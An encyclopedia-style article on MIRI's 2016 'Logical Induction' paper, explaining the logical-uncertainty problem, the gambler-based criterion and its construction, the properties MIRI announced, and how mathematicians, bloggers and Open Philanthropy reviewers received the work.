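# MIRI's 2016 announcement of the "Logical Induction" paper

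## What the paper proved

*Logical Induction* is a 2016 paper in mathematical logic and theoretical computer science that gives a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares announced it on the institute's blog on 12 September 2016, in *New paper* (2016). That autumn MIRI described itself as a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, whose technical work aimed to ensure that smarter-than-human AI would be good for the world. Much of that work belonged to agent foundations, the mathematical theory of reasoning and decision-making in idealised agents. Soares and Fallenstein had listed logical uncertainty as a research problem alongside decision theory in the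 programme's agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI was changing direction when the paper appeared, having announced in spring 2016 that half of its team would work on a new programme focused on machine learning.

### Uncertainty about settled facts

A computer can work out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, but someone who has not run the calculation has to guess, and a probability of about 10 per cent looks sensible. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a statement that logic or computation settles but that nobody has yet worked out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts it with uncertainty about an unseen coin toss, which thinking alone cannot resolve. The mathematician Qiaochu Yuan opened a blog post on the result, *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016),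 with a harder case, the 10¹⁰⁰th digit.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow a probability of 10 per cent that the digit is a 7. Under its laws, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, arithmetic can prove it, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", because any statement implies a provable one. A reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain that the digit is a 7. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning makes the probability 0. Coherent probabilities (those that obey all the laws) give every provable statement probability 1 and every refutable one probability 0. This amounts to assuming logical omniscience, which means that the reasoner knows every consequence of what it believes.

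Garrabrant and colleagues trace the difficulty to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. They credit later writers with a natural fix, which is to impose the law only once somebody has proved the implication. But this leaves open the main question of what the probability should be before then. In January 2015, Soares and Benya Fallenstein wrote, in the report announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), that there was still no satisfactory theory.

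### Two partial answers

By April 2016 there were two partial solutions to the problem of logical uncertainty. In MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016), Soares named two things a reasoner should do even when it is short of computing time. It should respect logical relations between statements. If a program cannot print both an odd number and an even number, the probabilities of "it prints an odd number" and "it prints an even number" should add up to at most 1, even before anyone has run the program. The reasoner should also learn statistical patterns among statements. After seeing many digits of π, for example, it should assign a probability of about 10 per cent to a distant digit being a 7.

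MIRI had separate algorithms for logical relations and frequencies. *Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Abram Demski and Soares, dealt with logical relations. Its algorithm made approximations to a coherent distribution respect patterns such as "each statement in this list implies the next" before the proofs were found. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, dealt with frequencies. In its setting, a predictor is given the results of many small computations and has to forecast the results of large ones, with no limit on the delay before it gets feedback on a forecast. The algorithm evaluates rival forecasters on sparse selections of their predictions.

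Soares reported that neither method seemed to help with the other's problem and that the two looked hard to reconcile. Part of the reason is that each method left some probabilities unconstrained. A reasoner can be coherent in the limit and still give 100 per cent to both of two incompatible claims until it runs the program. *Inductive Coherence* ruled that out for recognisable patterns of such claims, but it did not supply a base rate for digits of π. The frequency learners had the opposite fault. Garrabrant noticed in 2015 that an early version did not obviously settle on any probability for a single sentence. MIRI had seen these problems only in particular algorithms and had no proof that the two aims were incompatible, and they turned out to be compatible.

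In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant dates the work back to 2013. After visiting MIRI in August 2014, he proposed what he called the Benford test. An algorithm passes if it finds the right probability for claims such as "the first digit of this enormous number is a 1", whose truth looks random to any fast calculation. Benford's law, an empirical regularity about leading digits, suggests about 30 per cent for that claim. His group tried for roughly six months without passing the test. In March 2015 he found an algorithm that passed, which he describes as "really hacky and ugly", and soon afterwards he set out to find one method that would both pass the test and reach a coherent limit.

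In February 2016, on a walk to work, Garrabrant saw that both properties were special cases of a single one: no gambler who starts with finite wealth, sees each day's probabilities and bets whenever they like can reach infinite returns. One type of gambler profits from a reasoner that fails the Benford test, and another from a reasoner that is incoherent in the limit. Taylor pointed out that the construction would work if the gamblers' bets varied continuously with the probabilities, and the two had the core of the proof the same day. The next six months went mostly into cleaning up the theory.

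The April post described combining the two aims as the remaining problem, but by Garrabrant's account, he and Taylor had solved it two months earlier. The post probably left this out because, according to the same history, the group was undecided for much of that time about whether to make logical induction public.

### The criterion

"Logical Induction" turns the gambler idea into definitions. A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, each containing the one before. It represents a community of mathematicians who publish more theorems every day. In the paper's standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

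On day n the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and this price is the probability it assigns to the sentence. If "this digit is a 7" is priced at 0.2, anyone may buy shares in that sentence from the reasoner, or sell shares to it, at 20 cents each. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one per day. The strategy for day n assigns a formula to each of finitely many sentences. Each formula uses the prices through day n to calculate how many shares of its sentence to buy, with a negative number meaning a sale. The formulas must be continuous, so that a tiny change in price produces only a small change in the order. A trader is efficient if a program can write out its strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

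On any given day most sentences are still undecided, so the definition of exploitation considers the value of a trader's holdings in every plausible world. A world is plausible on day n if it marks sentences true or false in a way that agrees with everything in Dₙ and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each plausible world gives a dollar value to the trader's cash and shares combined. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over every day and every world plausible on that day, are bounded below but not above. This means that some fixed sum caps its losses in every plausible world, but no sum caps its gains.

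The simplest reasoner to exploit is one that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks a limited amount until the proof appears, then gains 50 cents every day. A trader can also profit when none of the sentences it bets on is ever decided. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with two sentences, neither of which is provable, although it is provable that at least one of them is true. A trader who buys ten shares in one at 20 cents and ten in the other at 30 cents spends $5. Once the deductive process outputs the combined statement, those shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

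The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploit the market, and a logical inductor is any sequence of prices that meets it. The criterion relaxes a classical argument for probability theory. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. A reasoner with limited time cannot meet that standard, since a bookmaker who knows a single logical fact that the reasoner lacks can build a Dutch book. Philosophers had asked for a weaker rule since the 1960s. The logical induction criterion is weaker because it considers only betting strategies that an efficient program can produce and allows any finite loss.

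The main theorem states that for every deductive process there is a computable logical inductor. The properties MIRI announced in September all follow from the logical induction criterion, so any algorithm that meets the criterion has them.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

The proof builds such a reasoner, starting with a list of every efficient trader. No program can always determine whether another runs in polynomial time, so the list pairs each program with each polynomial and uses the polynomial as a time limit. If the program has not produced a valid strategy for day n within that limit, it trades nothing that day. The resulting list includes every efficient trader and no inefficient ones.

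The next step gives each trader a budget of b dollars. The algorithm scales down any order that could push the trader's losses past b in some plausible world, and it shuts the trader down if its losses reach b. The budget doesn't affect a trader that would never have lost that much. An exploiting trader has limited losses by definition, so some whole-number budget is large enough not to affect it.

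The algorithm then reduces this infinite list of opponents to one by merging all the traders into a "trading firm". Trader k joins on day k, with a separate copy for each budget b, and the firm scales each copy's orders by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. These factors shrink fast enough that the firm can never lose more than $2, even if every trader loses its entire budget. If any trader exploits the market, the firm receives a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains, minus at most $2, so the firm exploits the market too.

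The last step is to find prices each day from which the firm cannot profit. Consider a rule that raises the price of each sentence the firm trades that day by the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, stopping at $1 and zero. This rule is continuous and maps the solid cube of possible prices to itself, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm either places no order for a sentence, buys it at $1, or sells it at zero, and none of these can make money.

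The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through rational prices until it finds ones at which the firm's trades on day n gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. The firm can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and $1 in total. It therefore does not exploit the market, so no efficient trader does.

The fixed point exists because each trader's orders vary continuously with prices. Without continuity, a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents" at any price under 50 cents and sell it at any other price. This trader would place an order at every price and always profit, because the sentence is true exactly when the trader buys it. A continuous trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must place no order at some price in between, and the algorithm can post that price. In effect, traders see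 prices only to a finite precision.

### A digit of π at 20 cents

A numerical example shows how the criterion produces the 10 per cent. Suppose each day's claim is that a certain digit of π is a 7, and the positions of these digits grow so fast that checking falls ever further behind. Suppose also that a share in each claim costs 20 cents, while only one claim in ten is true. A trader that sells one share in each of 1,000 claims takes in $200. About 100 of the claims turn out to be true, so it pays out about $100 and keeps the remaining $100 or so.

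If the trader sells a share every day without waiting for results, its possible losses have no limit, so under the definition it does not exploit the market, however good its average looks. After 1,000 days, nearly all of the claims it has bet against may still be open. If all of them are, some plausible world makes every one true, and in that world the trader owes $1,000 against the $200 it has received, a loss of $800. After 10,000 days, the same calculation gives a loss of $8,000.

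The trader in the proof therefore waits. It never has more than one share's worth of unsettled claims outstanding, which at 20 cents puts at most 80 cents at risk on open bets. To find out whether an old claim has been settled, it runs a check with a strict time limit and treats the claim as open until some check finishes; it may wait longer than it needs to, but it never counts an open bet as closed. It also phases its orders in to keep them continuous. It might sell nothing at 12.5 cents and work up to its full allowance at 15. (The published proof covers the opposite case, in which the price is too low and the trader buys. Selling is the mirror image.)

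A trader that waits skips most of the claims, and one in ten might not be the right rate for those it sells. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the sequence is pseudorandom, meaning that the frequency of true claims is the same in every selection that an efficient rule can pick out, even a rule that looks at the market prices. The trader's own schedule is such a rule, so the claims it sells are true at the same rate as the rest. For π, the result therefore depends on the assumption that no efficient method predicts these distant digits better than chance.

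Given that assumption, the trader loses on about one in ten of its sales. An unlucky start costs it a finite amount, but after that it earns roughly 10 cents per settled share, without end, and so exploits the market. A logical inductor's prices rule this out, so the price of the day's claim cannot stay at 20 cents or keep returning to it. The same argument rules out 15 cents and 11 cents, and a similar argument rules out 9 cents, where a trader could profit by buying. The price of the nth claim on day n must therefore approach 10 cents. Each claim keeps roughly that price until the reasoner has better information, and ends at $1 or zero.

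The same definition also makes prices reflect logical relations between statements. If "this program prints an odd number" costs 60 cents and "this program prints an even number" costs 50, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.10. At most one of the two can pay out, so the trader owes no more than $1 and keeps at least 10 cents. If such overpricing kept recurring across a list of programs that an efficient method can generate, the trader could repeat the sale forever, waiting each time for the earlier pair to settle. So the prices of such pairs must eventually add up to no more than $1, often long before anyone has run the programs.

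## How MIRI presented the result

In the announcement, Soares asked readers to imagine someone who watches mathematicians and programmers at work and, while waiting for proofs, guesses which claims will turn out to be true. The claims might include a famous conjecture in number theory or the claim that some program contains a bug. MIRI said that its algorithm "outpaces deduction" by assigning high probabilities to provable conjectures, and low ones to refutable conjectures, long before anyone can produce the proofs. Soares listed nine properties of every logical inductor, warned that the descriptions were "all quite vague", and referred readers to the paper for the exact statements. The list does leave out some of the conditions in the theorems.

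### The nine properties

Part of the list describes the probabilities in the limit, where they are coherent, meaning they obey all the laws of probability. Conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence also gives a logical inductor, so one can start with no axioms, condition on the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and get a logical inductor for arithmetic.

The property that MIRI called "scientific induction" concerns predicting sequences of observations. Logical inductors "dominate the universal semimeasure", meaning that they give every finite sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the semimeasure gives it. The universal semimeasure is the predictor at the centre of Solomonoff induction. Garrabrant and colleagues prove dominance for the limiting probabilities, a qualification that the blog post omits.

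Most of the other properties are about learning patterns early. MIRI illustrated "provability induction" with a mathematician like Ramanujan, whose conjectures are hard to prove but keep turning out to be true. A logical inductor learns to give each new conjecture a high probability as soon as it appears. Similarly, if an efficient method generates programs that all halt, the inductor learns to expect them to halt, however long they run. A reasoner who believed everything would do that too, but the inductor also learns to disbelieve that programs will halt when they provably never do. If a program runs forever but no proof of this exists, the inductor never becomes certain about it, but stops expecting it to halt within any time limit that a program can compute. MIRI saw this as support for a common intuition among computer scientists that the undecidability of the halting problem seldom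 interferes with reasoning about programs in practice.

Two more properties, respecting logical relations and learning the frequencies of pseudorandom sequences, were goals that MIRI had previously struggled to combine. Calibration is a related property. About 30 per cent of the sentences that the inductor prices at about 30 per cent should be true, and MIRI promised this "if the average frequency of truth converges". Without that condition, the general theorem guarantees only that the average error keeps returning towards zero, and it may move away in between.

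### A sentence about its own probability

The last two properties concern a reasoner's beliefs about itself, which can lead to paradox. Arithmetic can describe algorithms, including the one that sets the prices, so for each day n there is a sentence that amounts to "my probability for this sentence is below 50 per cent on day n". If the reasoner gives it 30 per cent, the sentence is true and the probability was far too low, but at 70 per cent the sentence is false and the probability was far too high.

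A logical inductor's price for the day's sentence approaches 50 cents. If the price is 40 cents, the sentence is true, and a trader who buys a share gains 60 cents. If the price is 60 cents, the sentence is false, and a trader who sells a share keeps the 60 cents. Anyone can settle these bets afterwards by recomputing the day's price. If prices repeatedly strayed noticeably from 50 cents, traders could collect such gains without end, which the criterion forbids.

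Each sentence is still true or false, depending on whether its price fell slightly below 50 cents. MIRI answered that the prices "oscillate pseudorandomly" around 50 cents, so no efficient method can tell which side the next one is on. The threshold can be any other number. If the sentences mention 80 per cent, their prices approach 80 cents and must fall just below it often enough for the sentences to look 80 per cent likely to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking how likely you think it is that your confidence in this very claim will be under 80 per cent at 10 a.m. tomorrow.

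Away from such thresholds, the inductor's knowledge of itself is good. If its price for a sentence is clearly inside or clearly outside a given range, it learns to be nearly certain which is the case. The theorem allows a margin of error at each end of the range. This margin shrinks over time, and the paradoxical sentences fall within it.

### Trusting its future beliefs

Self-trust is harder to get than self-knowledge. Gödel's incompleteness theorems put strict limits on how far a formal system can vouch for its own proofs, yet mathematicians routinely expect their later, better-informed opinions to be more reliable than their present ones. MIRI said that logical inductors do the same. Ask one how likely a claim is, given that it will later think the claim likely, and it answers "likely", even if it currently thinks the opposite. In rough notation, the theorem is

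E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where φ is the claim, p is any probability, and the wavy inequality allows an error that vanishes over time.

An example shows why prices have to behave this way. Suppose the inductor assigns a 20 per cent probability to later pricing a conjecture above 90 cents. By the theorem, it should now assign at least 18 per cent (0.2 × 0.9) to "the later price is above 90 cents and the conjecture is true". If it prices that combined claim at only 10 cents, a trader can buy one share and sell nine-tenths of a share in "the later price is above 90 cents" for 18 cents, keeping 8 cents. If the later price exceeds 90 cents, the combined share is by then worth about as much as the conjecture, so selling it covers the 90 cents the trader owes. Otherwise, both holdings are worthless. The trader keeps the 8 cents either way and can repeat the trade whenever the mistake recurs.

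Unlimited self-trust would still fail on a paradoxical sentence such as φ, defined as "in the future I will think φ is less than 50 per cent likely". If the future probability is 50 per cent or more, φ is false by definition, and a reasoner that deferred to its future self would be wrong. MIRI explained in a footnote that the inductor assigns φ a "very low" probability in this case. Given a future probability extremely close to 50 per cent, it assigns φ a probability extremely close to 50 per cent.

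The theorem permits both answers because it replaces the yes-or-no condition "the later probability is above p" with a weight that rises smoothly from 0 at p to 1 slightly above it. For the paradoxical sentence, any positive weight means that φ is false, so the theorem can hold only if the inductor's expected value for the weight is almost zero. It is, because the inductor has learned that its later price will be only slightly above 50 cents, if at all. Garrabrant and colleagues call this kind of self-trust "a subtle subject" that deserves a paper of its own.

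### Claims of significance

MIRI's main argument for the criterion was an analogy with the Dutch book argument for probability theory. MIRI believed the criterion "may serve a similar role" for reasoners who cannot work out every consequence of their beliefs. The support for this comes from the paper's list of 17 features that earlier writers had wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to have only two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation by efficient traders, and ten more followed from those two.

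The paper doesn't show that the algorithm has the other five features. One was impossible from the start, because no computable method that is coherent in the limit can also become certain of every universal claim after seeing all its instances. The algorithm also isn't efficient, and it has no way to choose which questions to spend time on. The paper reports no firm result on reasoning about impossible suppositions or on giving a new theory credit for explaining old evidence.

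The claim about Solomonoff induction was bolder. Solomonoff's method weighs all computable hypotheses about a stream of observations, favouring simple ones. It is an ideal for handling uncertainty about the world, but it does not cover uncertainty about mathematics. "Logical induction closes this gap", Soares wrote in the blog post. "Logical Induction" calls the same work "a partial solution" in its introduction. Soares's wording is defensible if the gap was the lack of any comparable theoretical ideal, and he had just described the algorithm as "theoretical rather than practical".

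MIRI hoped the work would lead to practical methods. In a footnote, it credits Solomonoff induction with giving rise to ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of many models and often work well, and suggests that logical induction could lead to new ones for logical uncertainty. The experts in these new methods would be traders, which only have to spot mistakes in the combined forecast rather than make predictions of their own. For example, if a statement and its double negation have different prices, a trader can profit without knowing what the statement means. Garrabrant and colleagues sketched a test but had not run it. It would involve choosing a narrow domain and a collection of very fast traders, finding approximately stable prices by a standard method such as gradient descent, and seeing whether the system learns to respect logical patterns.

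### Hopes for decision theory and alignment

Soares saw "a good chance" that the work would open new lines of study in metamathematics, decision theory, game theory and computational reflection. He was "cautiously optimistic" that it would improve understanding of decision theory, counterfactual reasoning and other problems in aligning AI with human values.

To choose between actions, an agent has to reason counterfactually about what would happen if it took each one. But if the agent is a deterministic program, its output is already a mathematical fact, so supposing a different output means supposing a contradiction, from which anything follows in standard logic. The slides by Garrabrant and colleagues, which Critch presented, compare this to asking what would happen if the first digit of π were 9. A logical inductor might help because it has to assign some probability to false statements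 until someone refutes them, and those probabilities might be sensible, though the paper doesn't guarantee that they are.

MIRI used a losing chess move to illustrate how logical induction might help AI systems learn human preferences. The usual way to infer what a person wants from their actions is to model them as a Bayesian reasoner pursuing some goal. Such a reasoner knows every consequence of the rules of chess, so if the person makes an unforced losing move, the model implies that they wanted to lose. A better model would allow for the person failing to see where the move leads, and the AI system would know about this limitation. MIRI thought that logical inductors might supply an idealised model of such a person. In the footnote, MIRI says only that logical induction "may help" and gives no algorithm for learning preferences.

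The post closed by calling the paper "a large piece of work" that undoubtedly still contained bugs, and it gave an address for errata.

### Talks, newsletter and fundraising

MIRI had begun presenting the result before the announcement. Critch gave a talk in San Francisco at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. *Andrew Critch* (EA Global, 2016) dates the talk to 6 August. The talk's full title described logical induction as "progress in AI alignment". The announcement linked to a recorded talk with two sets of slides, one more technical than the other. The more technical slides, by Garrabrant and colleagues, have the same August date, so the recording may well be of the same event. These slides summarize the idea as "a financial solution to the computer science problem of metamathematics".

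MIRI used the less technical slides to explain why an AI safety group wanted such a theory. Researchers can reason about a highly capable AI system before it exists by assuming that it is good at certain things. If it is good at choosing actions, it should roughly obey rational choice theory, and if it is good at learning from evidence, it should roughly obey probability theory. For a system that is good at thinking with limited computing power, the slide had question marks in place of a theory's name. MIRI's reason for working with logical sentences was more modest. It called them the simplest formal setting for studying reasoners with limited powers of deduction, in a reply published in 2016 by Open Philanthropy, a funder then reviewing its work.

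Another slide placed the "Garrabrant inductor", as the talks called it, beside the ideal agents of choice theory and probability theory. Those two theories had short lists of axioms sufficient to define good behaviour, but the slide again showed question marks for logical uncertainty. This qualifies the Dutch book analogy, because MIRI had a criterion with attractive consequences but no comparable set of simple axioms behind it. Critch also said that he had not expected anyone to "solve" the problem in this way for at least a decade, and that the same approach might solve other alignment problems that seemed out of reach.

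On 15 September, three days after the announcement, Critch spoke at MIRI's office in Berkeley to graduate students in mathematics, statistics and computer science. The programme, *MIRI Grad Student Seminar* (2016), says the seminar series was meant to find collaborators and future employees. It also says that a satisfactory solution to logical uncertainty "might follow from some recent progress", a more cautious description than the one in the blog post. Two weeks later, Benson-Tilsen led a workshop at the office on the construction, the proofs and the open problems.

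Garrabrant and colleagues toned down several lines in the slides for the more technical version of the talk. In the earlier set they proposed using logical inductors to "pose and solve new problems in AI alignment", and in the later one to "ask new questions" about it. They also said in the earlier set that the model could refine and expand game theory, economics and mechanism design, and in the later one that models of limited reasoners "could help". The abstract for Critch's talk on 28 November at the University of Pennsylvania's Logic and Computation Seminar did not mention AI (Critch, 2016). It presented the algorithm as a candidate model of "good reasoning" with limited computing resources. Its wording was almost identical to that of the Berkeley abstract, so the omission probably reflects the audience at both seminars more than a change of mind.

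In its *October 2016 Newsletter* (2016), MIRI told supporters that the paper was "our big announcement this month" and that the algorithm assigns reasonable probabilities to "mathematical, empirical, and self-referential claims". MIRI also listed four follow-up posts on its research forum. One showed that the set of logical inductors is not convex, so a mixture of two logical inductors may not be a logical inductor.

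In its 2016 fundraising appeal, MIRI also listed the paper first among recent developments, ahead of a grant from Open Philanthropy. Soares, who wrote the appeal, had set a "very ambitious" benchmark the year before of developing a fully naturalized version of AIXI by 2020. AIXI is an uncomputable model of an ideal agent that extends Solomonoff induction to choosing actions. The agent is not part of the world it reasons about, but a naturalized version would be. Soares called logical induction "a promising step in that direction" and said that questions remained about how far it could go. Donations beyond the basic target of $750,000 would help pay for more outside researchers to work on logical induction. The campaign raised $589,248 from 251 donors between 16 September and 31 October, and donations in November and December made up the shortfall.

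### The October question session

On 12 October, MIRI staff answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, in MIRI's *Ask MIRI Anything* (2016). A year earlier, Soares had named five open problems and said that he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years:

- reasoning well, in the long run, under logical uncertainty
- identifying the best available decision, given a model of the world and a set of goals
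- learning about an environment from inside it
- working out what an agent's goals refer to in a realistic model of the world
- reasoning about the behaviour of smarter reasoners

Soares now counted logical induction as serious progress on "two (maybe three)" of these problems, but didn't say which. Logical uncertainty must be one. The last problem is probably another, because the self-trust theorem is about a reasoner trusting its future self, which is a smarter reasoner.

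Another questioner asked Soares how the paper had changed his strategy. He said that it had hardly done so, partly because "it isn't that big a result". He found it mathematically exciting and said that it answered some longstanding philosophical questions, but it was "not a tool for aligning AI systems on the object level" and not very useful in isolation. These remarks are consistent if the five problems are steps towards a theory of good reasoning, which MIRI expected to need before it could align any AI system. The result did raise his confidence in MIRI's mathematical intuitions and methods, and he said that he would have lost that confidence after five years without results of this calibre. He also thought that MIRI had spent too long writing the paper up.

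The other answers were mostly warmer. One respondent, apparently Benson-Tilsen, called the framework "a large step forward" and said it was already giving preliminary insights into decision theory. In some cases, agents that used logical inductors to model the world learned sane beliefs about their own actions and the effects of those actions. The same respondent explained that a system able to prove that its future self proves only true statements would be inconsistent, but that this kind of self-trust becomes feasible if "proves" is weakened to "assigns high probability to" and "true" to "probably true". Rob Bensinger, who handled MIRI's research communications, said the institute was submitting the paper for publication.

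One questioner asked for "crisp predictions" of how the paper would be received. The respondent considered machine-learning researchers who already thought AIXI a useful theory and who spent a couple of hours on "Logical Induction", and gave a 70 per cent chance that at least 40 per cent of them would find the paper at least a third as interesting or useful as AIXI. The respondent also guessed that about half of mathematicians interested in both Bayesianism and Gödel's incompleteness theorem would find the result quite interesting after a similar effort.

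Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's authors, made the forecasts and gave the answer recorded in the forum's *All of Jessica_Taylor's Comments + Replies*. Taylor relied on personal experience of liking AIXI while seeing gaps in it, on conversations with like-minded researchers, and, for mathematicians, on the first reactions from mathematics blogs. Taylor admitted that the numbers might seem timid and explained that people rarely find things really interesting. The numbers are low, since the machine-learning forecast would come true even if 60 per cent of a sympathetic and well-informed group rated the paper at less than a third of AIXI's value. Taylor expected that researchers who saw no use in Solomonoff induction probably wouldn't find logical induction compelling either.

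## How outsiders received it

Bloggers began writing about the paper within days, and their first reactions were warm. On 14 September 2016 Peter McCluskey, an investor who blogs about AI and prediction markets, called the result "potentially important" and guessed that it would become at least as famous as Judea Pearl's work on causality, which is used in statistics, epidemiology and computer science. He called this an intuition and didn't say where the benefits would appear. He was "somewhat skeptical" that the result would matter much for AI safety, which was MIRI's reason for doing the work.

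McCluskey also thought that logical induction lets a reasoner evade Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but that overstates the result. Arithmetic still contains sentences that it can neither prove nor refute. A logical inductor gives those sentences probabilities that settle strictly between 0 and 1.

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson was probably the most influential early reader. MIRI told its supporters that the paper had been discussed on his blog, Shtetl-Optimized, and in the October question session its staff reported that he thought it "important and theoretically interesting". This is MIRI's summary of his opinion, but it came in a fairly candid list of evidence for people who couldn't judge the mathematics themselves. The list also included the poor reviews of MIRI's preliminary results and the lack of significant public endorsement of its decision theory from leading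 decision theorists.

### Mathematicians and a philosopher respond

Yuan published his post on 19 September on the n-Category Café, a group blog about mathematics, physics and philosophy. He pointed out that mathematicians already hold graded beliefs about open questions, and gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example. Another example was whether some very large number N is prime. Before anyone tries to divide it, a reasonable guess at the probability is 1/ln N, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10¹⁰⁰.

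Yuan hoped, "very speculatively", that logical induction would shed light on the informal probabilistic arguments that mathematicians build from guesses such as 1/ln N for the chance that a number N is prime. He mentioned Boklan and Conway's argument that there are no Fermat primes beyond the known ones. Fermat numbers have the form 2 to the power 2ⁿ, plus 1, so each is roughly the square of the one before. The guessed chance of being prime therefore roughly halves at every step, and the chances for all the remaining Fermat numbers add up to a small total. Mathematicians find this kind of reasoning persuasive, although it proves nothing and has no clear basis in ordinary probability theory.

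David Corfield, a philosopher who had written a book chapter on Bayesian reasoning in mathematics, was sympathetic to the project but doubted that the method captured what makes mathematicians believe conjectures. He quoted the mathematician John Morgan, who said that experts had no consensus about the Poincaré conjecture until William Thurston placed it inside a broader conjecture about three-dimensional spaces. Evidence for the broader conjecture then persuaded them that Poincaré's was true, even though Thurston's work had no direct bearing on it.

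Corfield thought the important part of such reasoning was spotting an analogy. Euler, for example, found the sum of the reciprocals of the square numbers by treating (sin x)/x as if it were a polynomial that could be factorised. The theorem that justified this step came later, in a framework Euler did not have. Corfield noticed that Garrabrant and colleagues had no way of directing their algorithm towards particular claims, and concluded that readers should "expect very little on this front".

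Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of the paper, answered that a logical inductor does detect analogies in one sense. If an efficient program can list pairs of hard statements, one about each of two kinds of mathematical object, and the statements in each pair are usually both true or both false, the inductor's probabilities for them will move closer together, except where a difference predicts the truth better. More broadly, he claimed that if mathematicians make their creative leaps by a procedure that a polynomial-time program could follow, a trader could bet on the results, and the inductor would have to become at least as accurate as the mathematicians.

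The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies take the form of paired lists, and Benson-Tilsen agreed. Benson-Tilsen's broader claim doesn't depend on paired lists, but it leaves Corfield's question open, because the trader stands in for whatever mathematicians do when they see a resemblance, and the theorem does not explain what that is. Yuan thought the question belonged more to cognitive science. In his view, the paper was about how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power should reason, and people could later compare human practice with that ideal.

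Corfield also gave an example of the problem of old evidence, the question of how a known fact can support a new theory. Suppose you have worked out a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off, and you are 50 per cent sure of it. A friend points out that if you set the height to zero, it gives the correct area for a flat ring. You already knew the area of a ring, but not that your formula agreed with it. If you had given a 10 per cent chance to the formula being wrong and still passing this test, your confidence should rise to 0.5/0.6, or about 83 per cent. A logically omniscient reasoner could not make this update, because it would have known from the start that the formula passed.

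Two of the best-known mathematicians in the thread pointed to other work. One of them, Terence Tao, mentioned a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak for a "Bayesian" version of complexity theory. It uses pseudo-distributions, which look like probability distributions to anyone with limited computing power. Tao added that the idea did not yet have much of a rigorous framework, and his comment did not assess logical induction.

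John Baez offered "bounded rationality" as a buzzphrase, using the economists' term for decision-making that takes into account the time and effort that thinking takes. He expected the idea to matter for a theory of probability for mathematical statements, and in turn for AI that can do mathematics. Soares replied that he was "pretty hopeful" that logical induction would lead to a good theory of bounded rationality, but he listed what was still missing, including a way to choose which computations are worth running. This is a large gap for Baez's purposes, since a theory of bounded rationality has to include a way to decide when to stop thinking.

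### What Open Philanthropy's reviewers found

Criticism of MIRI's approach came mainly from a funder, Open Philanthropy. In 2016 it asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent results, and MIRI sent five. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed four papers between them. Open Philanthropy published anonymised reviews of the three finished papers.

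"Logical Induction" was the fifth result, not one of those three papers, and was still unwritten and confidential when Open Philanthropy commissioned the outside reviews. MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, who wrote assessments for internal use. But two of the three published papers, *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, were its direct forerunners. The third, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, described a way for a theorem prover to reason about its own logic.

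Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains harsh reviews of the papers that led up to "Logical Induction". One outside reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" saw no reason to think its properties were the right ones to want. Its algorithm took doubly exponential time, and the reviewer suspected that there was no general way to tell how close an early estimate was to its final value. If so, someone who had to decide soon would not know how far to trust the estimate. Another reviewer wanted natural examples in which the algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not.

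"Asymptotic Convergence" fared no better with reviewers. One reviewer thought that any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive its main results "in a day or two". Another estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. This reviewer also thought it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to allow unlimited computing power when the original problem was a shortage of it.

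One of Open Philanthropy's advisers set out the argument about safety most fully. "Inductive Coherence" guarantees that a reasoner will eventually exploit certain patterns, but the adviser argued that a system that misses a pattern can be perfectly safe if it estimates its own uncertainty accurately. A system with the guarantee could also treat something false as certain today, provided that it would correct the mistake with more computing time. The adviser wanted to know whether a fixed system was behaving reasonably, and cited work on Q-learning, a common method for training AI systems by reward, as an example of research that helps. Q-learning tends to overestimate how good its options are, and researchers found a modified version that corrects this and also performs better in practice.

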